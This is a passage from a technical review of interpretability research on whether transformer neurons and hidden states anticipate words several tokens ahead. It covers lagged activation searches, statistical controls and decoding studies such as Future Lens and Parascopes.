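Entropy neurons hardly favour any token. They have large output weights, but these point in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. If $s$ is the scale by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, then, leaving aside the other details of normalisation,

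$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{W_U\,(x + a\,w^{\text{out}})}{s(x + a\,w^{\text{out}})} \approx \frac{W_U\,x}{s(x + a\,w^{\text{out}})}$$

The neuron increases $s$, which shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less confident without much changing the logits' order. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied six of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer. They fixed each neuron at its average activation, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it constant. Holding the scale constant removed most of the effect on the model's loss for some of the six, but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In a Pythia model, they also found last-layer neurons that move the prediction towards or away from plain word frequencies.

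### Where an anticipatory neuron could sit

These last-layer neurons can't carry a plan to a later position, because no attention heads come after them to pass their output on. At most, they could promote words that suit a plan the model had stored elsewhere.

This argument excludes only one layer, but experiments suggest that the useful region ends much earlier. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematical word problems. They skipped one layer at every position up to a randomly chosen point and measured how much the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly changed the computation at those positions, apart from a few layers near the top. For the current prediction, layers in the second half mattered about as much as early ones. The study recorded the largest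 change, not the average, so it should catch even occasional use within those problems. But ten problems are a small sample, and a model might prepare more for a rhyming couplet than for arithmetic.

Evidence from individual neurons is similar. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, computed how much every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributed to the logit of the correct next token, at each position in 100 web documents. In layer 0, the neuron with the largest contribution was active before the position where the model predicted the token more than half the time. This became less common in later layers.

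But a neuron in layer 0 probably isn't anticipating anything. Its input contains little information beyond its own token, and later predictions depend on the neuron because they depend on that token. *Universal Neurons* found that neurons for particular words or parts of words were concentrated in the first two layers. A neuron that anticipates a word has to come after the model has combined enough context to guess that word. In a random sample of neurons, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. The most promising layers to search are therefore those after the first few, up to around the middle of the network. Neuron 892, in layer 31 of 36, is well past this range.

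This adds to the drawback of searching by output weights, as Miller and Neo did. Prediction neurons become common at about the depth where influence on later positions fades. In earlier layers, a neuron's output passes through more layers that can transform it before it reaches the unembedding.

### The case for plain neurons

Sparse features became popular largely because researchers believed a computation would involve too many neurons to follow. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of prompts such as "The secretary near the cars" and "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to choose the important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 more to check the choice. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the logit difference between the two verb forms.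 To make the gradient more reliable, they treated the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for each text.

The model kept almost its full preference for the correct verb when all but about 200 chosen neurons were set to their average activation. When the chosen neurons were set to their averages instead, the preference almost vanished. Sparse features did about equally well. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse because they used the MLP's output vector instead of the activations of its hidden units. This choice alone made the circuits about a hundred times larger.

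In a second task, Llama had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

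None of these tasks involved a later word. The verb, the capital, and the answers to further tests on addition and antonyms all came immediately after the prompt, and the scores measured effects on the next token's logits. The same method could be applied to a later word $t$ by feeding the model the actual text and scoring each neuron at position $i$ by

$$\alpha_n = a_n^{(i)}\, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{logit}_t^{(i+k-1)}}{\partial a_n^{(i)}}, \qquad k \ge 2$$

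The logit here is the one the model computes just before the word appears, and because the text is fixed, an earlier neuron can affect it only through attention. *ADAG* uses scores of this kind to measure how far a neuron's influence reaches, not to test whether the neuron represents the later word. A high score wouldn't establish that it does, because a neuron that encodes "Dallas" also helps the model write "Austin" later. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so the score omits any effect a neuron has by making a later head attend to its position.

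These results make plain neurons worth searching again, at least as a low-compute first attempt in models without transcoders, but they don't make it likely that a single neuron stands for a single coming word. *Universal Neurons* took the rarity of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most behaviour, and a circuit of 200 neurons is compatible with that. A sensible search would probably use probes to find promising positions and layers, then score the neurons there, and add sparse features where someone has already trained them.

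| Unit | Training cost | Ease of reading | Risk of missing the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | None | Often poor, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things | High if the search takes neurons one at a time and the signal involves many; lower if it scores them together |
| Sparse features | High, especially for cross-layer transcoders, unless someone has released them for the model | Usually the best, though descriptions can be wrong | Moderate, since a faint signal may end up in the reconstruction error |
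| Whole-vector directions | Low, one small probe for each layer and lead | Shows that information is present, but not which units carry it | Low if the word is known in advance and the information is linear; high for words nobody thought to test |

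## Recording activations and measuring how far they precede a word

The 2023 comment implies a fairly simple search. A researcher generates a lot of text with the model, records every neuron's activation at every token, and looks for neurons that are unusually active two or three tokens before a particular word. The same procedure works for sparse features.

### The lagged search

Take GPT-2 Large and the word "apple". The search has five steps:

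1. Give the model many different prompts and let it continue each one for a few hundred tokens, sampling every token from the model's own probabilities.
2. Record the activation $a_n(i)$ of every neuron $n$ at every position $i$, which is its value after the model has read token $x_i$ and before the sampler has picked $x_{i+1}$.
3. Find every place where the model wrote "apple".
4. Step back $k$ tokens from each of these places, for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and beyond, and collect the activations there.
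5. Compare them with activations at matched positions, which resemble the others in chosen respects but don't have "apple" coming up.

At two bytes per activation, step 2 would produce about 3.7 terabytes of data for ten million tokens from GPT-2 Large. However, the researcher only needs to save the text. No position can attend to a later one, so running the finished text through the model again reproduces the original activations, apart from rounding. A program can add these activations to running totals and then discard them.

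The researcher also has to decide what counts as the word. GPT-2 distinguishes tokens with and without a leading space, and a rarer word may take several tokens. Aligning the recordings on the word's first token makes sense, since the later tokens are often easy to guess from it.

Let $P_k$ be the set of positions $k$ tokens before the word $w$, and $C_k$ the set of matched positions. The simplest lead score is the difference between the neuron's average activation in the two sets, divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_n$:

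$$D_n(w,k) = \frac{\bar a_n(P_k) - \bar a_n(C_k)}{\sigma_n}$$

An alternative is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. If $i$ is a random position from $P_k$ and $j$ a random position from $C_k$, then

$$A_n(w,k) = \Pr\left(a_n(i) > a_n(j)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left(a_n(i) = a_n(j)\right)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means that the neuron doesn't tend to be more active in either set, 1 means that it is always more active before the word, and 0 means that it is always less active. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few very large values have little effect on it. The difference in means is more sensitive to a neuron that activates rarely but strongly.

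*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* serves a similar purpose by giving every token a yes/no label and computing how much of a neuron's variance the label accounts for. The label could be "the word $w$ comes $k$ tokens later", but the result would be tiny for rare words. If the label is true at a share $\beta$ of positions, and the neuron's average activation differs by $d$ standard deviations between the two groups, the label accounts for $\beta(1-\beta)d^2$ of the variance. For a word that makes up one token in 50,000, even a difference of three standard deviations accounts for less than 0.02%. The lead scores don't shrink this way for rare words.

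The scores are most informative when compared across leads. A next-word neuron should score highest at $k=1$, and its score should fall quickly at longer leads. The commenter's neuron should already score well at $k=2$ or $k=3$. But the true lead may vary between occurrences, because a model about to produce "apple" might write "an apple" or "a shiny red apple". Aligning at one exact distance would then spread the signal thinly over several leads, so it also helps to score whether the word appears anywhere in the next ten or so tokens.

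### Why the model has to write the text

*Emergent response planning in LLMs* uses text generated by the model because it studies what the model itself is about to write. It would be easier to run the model over a large collection of human writing, as Miller and Neo did when they checked the "an" neuron, but a human author chose the later words in that text. A neuron that is active before "apple" in a published recipe may help the model predict what the author will write, but the model isn't about to write anything itself.

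Human-written text and text generated by the model can differ a good deal. In Miller and Neo's sample, "an" occurred about eight times as often as it was GPT-2 Large's top prediction. Sampling would produce "an" more often than always taking the top prediction, but a model's word choices still differ from those of human writers. Words to which the model gives a 5% chance appear 5% of the time on average in text sampled from its own probabilities, but not necessarily in human text.

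Generated text has its own problems. Small models repeat themselves, which inflates the number of stock phrases, and settings that make the output more coherent often do so by excluding unlikely words. Human text is still useful as a second check. A neuron that anticipates "apple" in the model's own writing but never in similar passages by people may be responding to a quirk of the generated sample.

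### What an activation can predict when the text so far is fixed

Suppose the model has read "For lunch she picked", and a researcher samples 1,000 continuations. In 120 of them, "apple" is the second token. Each neuron's activation at "picked" is the same in all 1,000 runs, because it depends only on the text up to there. The random draws that separate the 120 runs from the rest happen afterwards, so the researcher can't use any neuron's activation at "picked" to predict which continuation will occur, even if the neuron is closely connected with apples.

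An activation can only track the probability that the word will appear:

$$p_k(w \mid x_{\le i}) = \Pr\left(x_{i+k} = w \mid x_{\le i}\right)$$

For $k=1$ this is simply the model's output. For $k=2$ it is an average over every token that could come in between, weighted by that token's probability. For $k=3$ there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens in between, so in practice the researcher has to estimate the probability by sampling. With $S$ continuations,

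$$\hat p_k(w) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left[x^{(s)}_{i+k} = w\right]$$

which is the share of continuations with the word in the right place. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) uses the same idea for grammar. It takes the proportion of sampled completions that fit one reading of an ambiguous sentence as the degree to which the model expects that reading.

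In the example, the estimate is 12%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. For a rare word with a true probability of one in 50,000, reducing the standard error to a tenth of that probability takes about five million continuations from a single prefix. It helps to stop each continuation one token early and average the probability that the model gives to $w$ at the last step, instead of counting how often the sampler picks $w$. This estimate has the same expected value and never a larger variance.

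Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a more systematic version. They start from one complete response, go through it token by token, and at each position list the tokens that the model might well have chosen. They sample a batch of continuations from each alternative and record how each one turns out. Then they weight the results by the model's probabilities:

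$$o_t = \sum_{u} \Pr(x_t = u \mid x_{<t}) \sum_{s} \Pr\left(x^{(s)}_{>t} \mid x_{<t}, x_t = u\right) R^{(s)}_u$$

Here $u$ runs over the alternatives at position $t$, and $R^{(s)}_u$ encodes the outcome of a continuation, such as the final answer to a question. The lagged search needs the probability that the word appears at the chosen lead. Setting $R$ to 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, and replacing the inner weighted sum with a simple average over each batch, gives that probability. Analysing one response takes on the order of millions of tokens, according to *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025).

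Bigelow and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5 and found many cases in which a single token changed the outcome. For one question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token of the response, when a wrong name suddenly became the most likely. Before such a fork, no activation can show which way the text will go. Some forks came at punctuation marks and other tokens that seem unimportant. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that unexpected forks might mean a model determines the outcome as it samples each token, without having planned it.

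The probability also explains what the lead score measures. If the researcher compares positions before the word with all positions, instead of matched ones, then in text that the model has sampled from its own probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_n(i) \mid x_{i+k} = w\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[a_n(i)\right] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(a_n(i),\; p_k(w \mid x_{\le i})\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_k(w \mid x_{\le i})\right]}$$

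The left side is the difference in means. The right side does not depend on which word the sampler drew. A high score therefore means that the neuron tends to be more active at prefixes where the word is more likely to follow, and the draws only add noise. A researcher with enough computing power could leave out the draws and correlate each activation with the estimated probability. The equation generally fails for human text, where the frequency of the later word depends on the writer.

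Always taking the most likely token would remove the randomness but hide most of the information, because a word with a 45% chance of appearing could look the same as one with no chance.

Any link between a neuron and a later word therefore comes from differences between prefixes. Besides comparing activations with a simpler predictor, a researcher can compare them with those of another model that reads the same text, as Zur and colleagues did. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.2 3B, as it worked through ten maths word problems, to predict the distribution of its final answers. They then trained probes to predict the same distribution from the activations of Gemma-2 2B, which only read Llama's text. At layer 8 the error was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, while always choosing the most common answer gave 0.85. (The error is KL divergence, which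 is zero for a perfect prediction.)

So most of the information about the answer in Llama's activations was also available to another model given the same text. The remaining gap may reflect something about Llama's own next steps, though Gemma is a smaller model and may have represented the problems less accurately. The same comparison would be a good test for a candidate neuron. If the best neuron in a different model tracks the chance of "apple" equally well, the first neuron probably reflects what the text makes likely for any writer.

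### False positives and how to control for them

A neuron can get a high lead score for "apple" without representing the upcoming word, most obviously when "apple" is already in the text. A story that has mentioned an apple will probably mention one again, so a neuron that responds to having read "apple" will often be active shortly before the next one. Researchers can deal with this by counting only the first occurrence in each text, including the prompt. If that leaves too few cases, they can instead compare positions that all have an earlier "apple" at a similar distance, but only some of which are followed by another.

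The effect of topic is harder to remove. A passage about an orchard makes "apple" likely for hundreds of tokens, and any neuron that responds to fruit or farming will be active throughout. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* describes neurons that get a summary of the text from attention heads that attend broadly and depend only weakly on content. Taking matched positions from the same passage removes much of the effect of topic. A stricter control uses positions that precede a related word, such as "pear", by the same number of tokens. If the neuron is as active before "pear" as before "apple", it represents something broader than the word "apple".

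A neuron can appear to anticipate a word when it only detects the start of a stock phrase. In "once upon a time", "upon" comes two tokens before "time", so a neuron that detects "upon" will appear to anticipate "time". Researchers can control for this by comparing positions that share the same last two or three tokens, or by subtracting what a table of common word sequences would predict. A simpler check is whether the neuron is active before the word in many different phrases.

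A neuron that stays active for a whole paragraph will be active both two and twenty tokens before every word in it, so its score will be nearly the same at every lead. To detect such neurons, the researcher can replace each occurrence of the word with a random position 20 to 50 tokens away in the same text and recompute the score, which will be about the same if the neuron stays active throughout. *Universal Neurons* found neurons in the first three layers whose activity depends on a token's position in the text, which can have a similar effect. Matching on position controls for these. The random shift could also reject a neuron that does anticipate the word, because a model might represent a word for a whole sentence before producing it. Such a neuron would probably become less active soon after the word appears, whereas a neuron that responds to the topic would stay active.

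A neuron can also seem to anticipate a word because the model nearly chose that word earlier. Suppose "apple" has a 30% chance of being the next token, but the sampler picks "red" and "apple" follows. An ordinary next-word neuron for "apple" will have been active two tokens before the word appears. To rule this out, researchers can compare positions where the word is equally likely to come next, or keep only positions where that probability is very low. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) reports a similar check on a network that predicts one character at a time. One unit's activation often peaked at the ends of words. The network's expectation of a space didn't seem to explain these peaks, because the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability of a space was only 0.08.

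Training may make near misses common. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. Rofin and colleagues point out that it can therefore learn a feature because the feature helps at one position, and also compute it at another where it has no immediate use. They call this circuit sharing. A neuron that helps produce "apple" could become active a token or two early just because the context there is similar.

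Some near misses may not be false positives, though. The commenter imagined several keywords competing to come next and suppressing each other, which would look a lot like a near miss where "red" comes first and "apple" follows. It seems best to report the score with and without this control.

The "an" neuron could pass all these tests. It is active at "picked" before "an apple" even if the text has never mentioned apples. It is less active before "a pear", it doesn't stay active, and "apple" may have almost no chance of coming directly after "picked". Excluding this neuron requires another control that matches the tokens between "picked" and the noun. "An apple" is then compared with "an egg" or "an hour", and the "an" neuron should be about equally active before each. A neuron that represented "apple" would still be more active before "an apple", even if it had also helped to choose "an".

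Matching can also be too strict. If two positions shared all their preceding text, every activation would be identical and no lead score could distinguish them. Each control narrows the claim from "active before the word" to "more active before the word than expected from these properties of the text", and there is no neutral way to decide when to stop adding controls.

### How many tests, and how rare the word is

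The size of the search is a problem in itself. The following two calculations are illustrations, not measurements.

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers. Documentation on Mintlify gives the model a width of 1,280 and an MLP layer four times as wide, which makes 5,120 neurons per layer and 184,320 in all. Hugging Face lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Testing every neuron against every token at three leads takes

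$$184{,}320 \times 50{,}257 \times 3 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{10}$$

tests, or 28 billion. A threshold that works for a small network is useless at this scale. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports switching off each of a network's 1,300 units in turn and keeping those whose effect was more than three standard deviations below the average. If the effects were normally distributed, about two units would pass by chance. The same threshold on 28 billion tests would let through about 37 million pairs. To expect no more than 0.05 false alarms, the researcher would have to demand roughly seven standard deviations.

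Activations are far from normally distributed, and occurrences in the same text aren't independent, so even that figure is only a guide. It is more reliable to split the generated texts in two, use one half to pick perhaps a thousand candidates, and test only those on the other half. This protects against chance results but not against the effects of topic or stock phrases, which will appear in both halves.

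For the second illustration, take a neuron that is active at 2% of all positions but at 30% of positions three tokens before a certain word. This is a 15-fold lift, which sounds impressive. Suppose the word makes up one token in 50,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the word comes three tokens later, given that the neuron is active, is

$$\frac{0.30 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000}}{0.02} = 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. In ten million tokens the word occurs 200 times, and the neuron is active before 60 of those occurrences. It is also active at about 200,000 positions in total.

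The neuron would be active before about four of the 200 occurrences by chance, so 60 is about 28 standard deviations above the expected number under a simple model of independent positions. The pair would easily pass the strictest threshold. But if the neuron is treated as either active or inactive, its AUC is only 0.64, and 99.97% of its activations aren't followed by the word at that lead. Even if the word can come at any of the next 20 positions, with the same lift at each, the chance that it follows is at most 0.6%, so it would be odd to call the activity an intention to produce the word.

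To count as anticipating the word, a neuron would have to be much more selective. If it were active at only 0.01% of all positions but still at 30% of the positions before the word, the word would follow 6% of its activations. That is far from certain, but some uncertainty is unavoidable because the later tokens have not been sampled yet.

The search should report both the share of the word's occurrences that the neuron precedes and the share of the neuron's activations that the word follows. The texts that activate a neuron most can be used to estimate only the second share, and only for the neuron's strongest activations. Arora and colleagues used such texts to describe a neuron in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B as active before forms of "be" in any language. Their description doesn't include how many forms of "be" appear without the neuron being active first. Layer 29 is also near the top of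 that 32-layer model, where one would expect a neuron that predicts the next word.

### The closest existing studies

No published study seems to have run this search on single MLP neurons while a transformer generates its own text, although one could exist under another name. Large studies of neurons still concentrate on the next token. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), for instance, characterises groups of neurons by how the model's top predictions for the next token change without them. Studies that look further ahead mostly use whole activation vectors. In the control on general text in *Where's the Plan?*, for example, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than word frequencies.

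The nearest match is in an appendix to *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* by Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025; not the Wu who studied pre-caching). For each of the 100 most common English words, they recorded Llama 3's hidden states from two tokens before the word to two tokens after it. At each distance, they looked for coordinates of the hidden state that stayed close to their average value across all occurrences of the word in a training text. They then tested whether this pattern picked out the right positions in another text. They found usable patterns both before and after the word, with fewer coordinates involved before it. The patterns generally worked better for words with a specific meaning than for prepositions.

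This is effectively a lagged search, but it falls short of the commenter's proposal in several ways. Llama processed existing text rather than generating it. The coordinates belong to the residual stream, so each one sums the outputs of many neurons and attention heads. The method selects coordinates that are steady before the word, without requiring them to differ elsewhere. It also doesn't control for topic or stock phrases, and very common words are especially likely to occur in such phrases.

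In their work on pre-caching, Wu and colleagues computed correlations for individual coordinates at a range of distances, but they used a toy transformer and correlated the coordinates with numbers the model had already received.

The best example of a single unit whose activity matters several words later comes from an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a memory from each token to the next. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) switched off an LSTM's 1,300 units one at a time and tested whether it still preferred the right verb in sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy". Two units stood out. Switching off one reduced accuracy from 92% to 48% on plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and switching off the other reduced it from 87% to 54% on singular subjects followed by a plural noun.

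Lakretz and colleagues also measured how well each unit's activity predicted the subject's grammatical number as the sentence went on. They trained a classifier on activity at the subject and computed its AUC at every later word. The AUC stayed high up to the verb for the two units, but for the rest of the network it dropped to about zero at the second noun, because the other units had switched to encoding that noun's number.

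In "the boys near the car greet", the plural unit takes on its value at "boys", four words before the verb it influences. That timing fits anticipation, and the researchers tested the effect by intervention rather than inferring it from a correlation. But the unit stores a fact about a word the network has already read, and it helps to choose the verb's form, not which verb to write. An LSTM unit can also keep a value by itself from one token to the next. A transformer computes each neuron afresh at every position, so a neuron that stayed active from "boys" to "greet" would need attention to keep supplying the same information.

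## Decoding later words from a model's internal state

If superposition spreads information about a later word across many neurons, the word could still be decodable from all of them together. To test this, researchers take the whole vector at one position and layer, $h^{(\ell)}_i$, and measure how well they can predict the word $k$ tokens later from it alone. The vector has thousands of coordinates, so the result depends heavily on the decoder and the baseline.

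### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried four methods of decoding up to four tokens ahead from a single internal state of GPT-J-6B. GPT-J-6B is an open model from 2021 with 28 layers.

Two of the methods are linear. One maps the state directly to a logit for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. The other maps it to the final-layer state the model will have when it is about to write the later word:

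$$\hat h^{(L)}_{i+k-1} = f\left(h^{(\ell)}_i\right)$$

The model's own unembedding then turns this predicted state into a word. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", a good map would turn the state at "in" into one that predicts "York", the word after "New". Kim and Lee adapted this method for the position before "a" or "an".

The other two methods use the model itself as the decoder. In the third, the researchers copied the state at "in" over the state at the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let the model continue. If the model is now more likely to produce "New York City", the copied state must have carried that information, since the new prompt doesn't mention the building. The fourth method replaces the unrelated prompt with ten vectors, trained so that the model's predictions after the state is copied match its predictions in the original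 text.

This learned prompt worked best, matching GPT-J's top prediction for later tokens more than 48% of the time at the best layers. A table of token pairs from 900,000 documents was right 20.1% of the time at a lead of 2. The linear maps mostly scored between 20 and 30% at layer 14, depending on the type of token the model had just read. Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For names that span several tokens, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at leads of 2, 3 and 4, which Pal and colleagues describe as similar to the overall results or slightly lower.

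The learned prompt predicted later tokens most accurately at layer 14, halfway through the network, and the next token most accurately at the last layer. This agrees with evidence from Csordás and colleagues that later positions make little use of the second half of a network.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. In the transplants, they also supplied the actual tokens in between. At a lead of 2, the model was therefore given "Tell me something about New" and only had to add "York", which it might have done without the transplanted state. Running the same prompts without the transplant would test this, and the table of token pairs is at best a weak substitute. The learned prompt was right 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30% and 95% of the time when it was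 above 90%, so much of the success seems to come from places where the text allows few plausible continuations.

The gap between the learned prompt and the linear maps is also hard to interpret. The linear map to a hidden state has almost 17 million weights, and the researchers fitted it to 100,000 examples, so more data might have improved it. Or the state at "in" may not contain "York" directly. It could represent the building and that a location comes next, and the remaining layers could work out the city from that. Pal and colleagues turned to transplants partly because they thought the model's own weights might hold memorised steps that help with decoding.

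### Attributes of a whole response

In *Emergent response planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues looked much further ahead but didn't try to recover most of the words. They took the model's state at the end of a prompt and trained probes to predict six attributes of the response:

- how many tokens it would contain
- how many reasoning steps it would take
- which animal would appear in a story
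- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The main experiments covered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions, which had no chat training. Each model always produced its most likely token, so it had exactly one response to each prompt.

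The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for chat models, and less strongly for base models. On the other four attributes, the probes did better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five options, and 50% for the two yes/no attributes. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, though less accurately. The probes also predicted a response's length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

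Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at points during the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on local choices, and finally returns to the plan. But they had also added training examples, described in their appendix, by cutting responses off several tokens before the key word. The probes therefore trained mostly on states from the start of a response and from just before the key word, where they also did best, so the choice of training data may partly explain the dip in the middle. The test data included these extra examples too, so some of the main scores may come from positions much closer to the key word than the end of the prompt is.

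A more basic problem is that the experiment's only baseline was guessing. A request for an essay gets a long answer, and a maths problem with many parts takes many steps, so a program that only read the prompt could predict a good deal about the response. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's internal state represents the coming answer or only the request.

Hanna and Ameisen object to the word "planning". Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans its response whenever a probe's predictions are better than trivial, but Hanna and Ameisen require a causal role. When they repeated Dong and colleagues' animal experiment, their swaps changed the animal in fewer than 30% of cases in every model they tested this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also reports that the probes' F1 was near 0.6 for Qwen-3 8B and 32B but below 0.5 for the other Qwen-3 models, whereas Dong and colleagues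 had found that larger models within a family were easier to decode.

The swap had the most effect in Llama-3 8B, the only model that both teams tested. Hanna and Ameisen concede that several features in different places might need to change together. They also tested only the choice of animal, so a model could still use a representation of length or of the number of steps. Dong and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but they had already described the causal question as a primary challenge for future work, so the two teams disagree more about terminology than about the evidence.

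### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the coming paragraph from the model's internal state at the blank line before it. They generated roughly a million texts with Llama 3.2 3B and used two decoders.

The first decoder is a transplant like the one in *Future Lens*. The researchers copied the state at the blank line, from every layer, into a prompt that contained only a start marker and a blank line, then let the model write up to 128 tokens. The second decoder is a linear map from the state to the 1,024 numbers that represent the paragraph in SONAR, a separate model that compresses and reconstructs text. SONAR then turns the predicted numbers into text.

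For comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues also gave the model the blank prompt followed by the first few tokens of the real paragraph. They scored each decoded paragraph by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the real paragraph, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The blank prompt alone scored 0.20, and adding five real tokens raised this to 0.50. The transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. The model scored 0.82 when it rewrote the paragraph with all the preceding text available.

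The state was therefore about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens, though those tokens couldn't necessarily be decoded from it. The decoders seem to have recovered mostly the paragraph's subject, which an opening like "Volcanoes form where tectonic plates" also reveals. When GPT-4o mini judged the results, 76% of the linear map's paragraphs were at least in a related field, compared with 51% for ten real tokens and 43% for the transplant. But only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% for the transplant and 17% for five real tokens. Decoding an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt worked less well, and even basic details matched in only 24% of cases.

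A text about volcanoes usually stays on volcanoes, so a decoder given only the previous paragraph might also do fairly well. The study has no such baseline, but it does include an experiment in which the subject changes. Gemma 2 9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and the researchers transplanted states from around the blank line between them. Over 20 pairs, the average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. The state at the blank line evidently contains information about more than the first topic. However, the researchers chose the topics in advance, and in a related test the prompt named them, so attention may simply have retrieved the second topic from the instructions when it was due.

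That related test mixed layers from two runs whose second paragraphs were about kidney disease and monster trucks. Layers 60 to 80% of the way through the network influenced the topic most, which is later than the peak in GPT-J. However, the state at the blank line also determines the paragraph's first word, and a paragraph that starts with "Monster" will probably be about monster trucks. Some of the influence may have passed through that word, and that part would be weak evidence of what information later positions get from the state.

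### How a probe can succeed without the model using the information

A probe can memorise its training examples. Hanna and Ameisen had roughly 600 prompts for each model, which leaves about 360 for training, and a state in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, even a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Testing the probe on new prompts reveals this, but not whether it has memorised which label goes with each word, because the same words occur in the new prompts. A probe that has memorised those labels can succeed on stock phrases from the current token alone.

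A probe can also find a copy of an earlier word that the model doesn't use. Attention heads bring in a lot of information from earlier positions, so if a story begins with a mouse, a probe may find "mouse" in the state at the end of the prompt and correctly predict that the word will come up again. When the model gets to that word, it may attend to the first mention instead of the copy. This is also why Hanna and Ameisen's swaps didn't quite rule out a plan.

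Regularities in the prompts can have the same effect without any copying. Suppose a model usually adds a fish to stories about boats and a rabbit to stories about gardens. A probe that detects boats will predict "fish" well above chance, even if the model doesn't represent any animal until it is about to name one.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe in two steps: assign a random label to each word in the vocabulary, then relabel the whole dataset accordingly. If "walk" gets the label "noun", it is a noun everywhere. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can't have learned them, and a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's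 selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may have learned the task itself instead of reading information already present in the model's internal state. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for labelling parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a reason for some caution about the networks that Dong and colleagues used.

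To check whether a probe is memorising token pairs, a researcher could assign each current token a random "future word" and keep the pairing fixed. If a probe learned these pairings almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones might come from memorisation. This control wouldn't detect a probe that relies on anything beyond the current token, such as the topic.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task fairly trivial and unlike natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations instead. A probe that needs a lot of capacity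 or data to reach its accuracy gets a worse score.

Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the animal stories, the equivalent control would shuffle the animals among prompts with the same setting.

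### How far ahead decoding works

Even a selective probe needs to be compared with a predictor that reads only the text. The most careful example is *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, by Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026). They gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the same instruction, "Write a long story", 500 times each, so that differences between prompts couldn't help the probe. Another model then picked out the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the types of the events to come. For comparison, the researchers used the same kind of probe on a separate text model's embeddings of the story so far.

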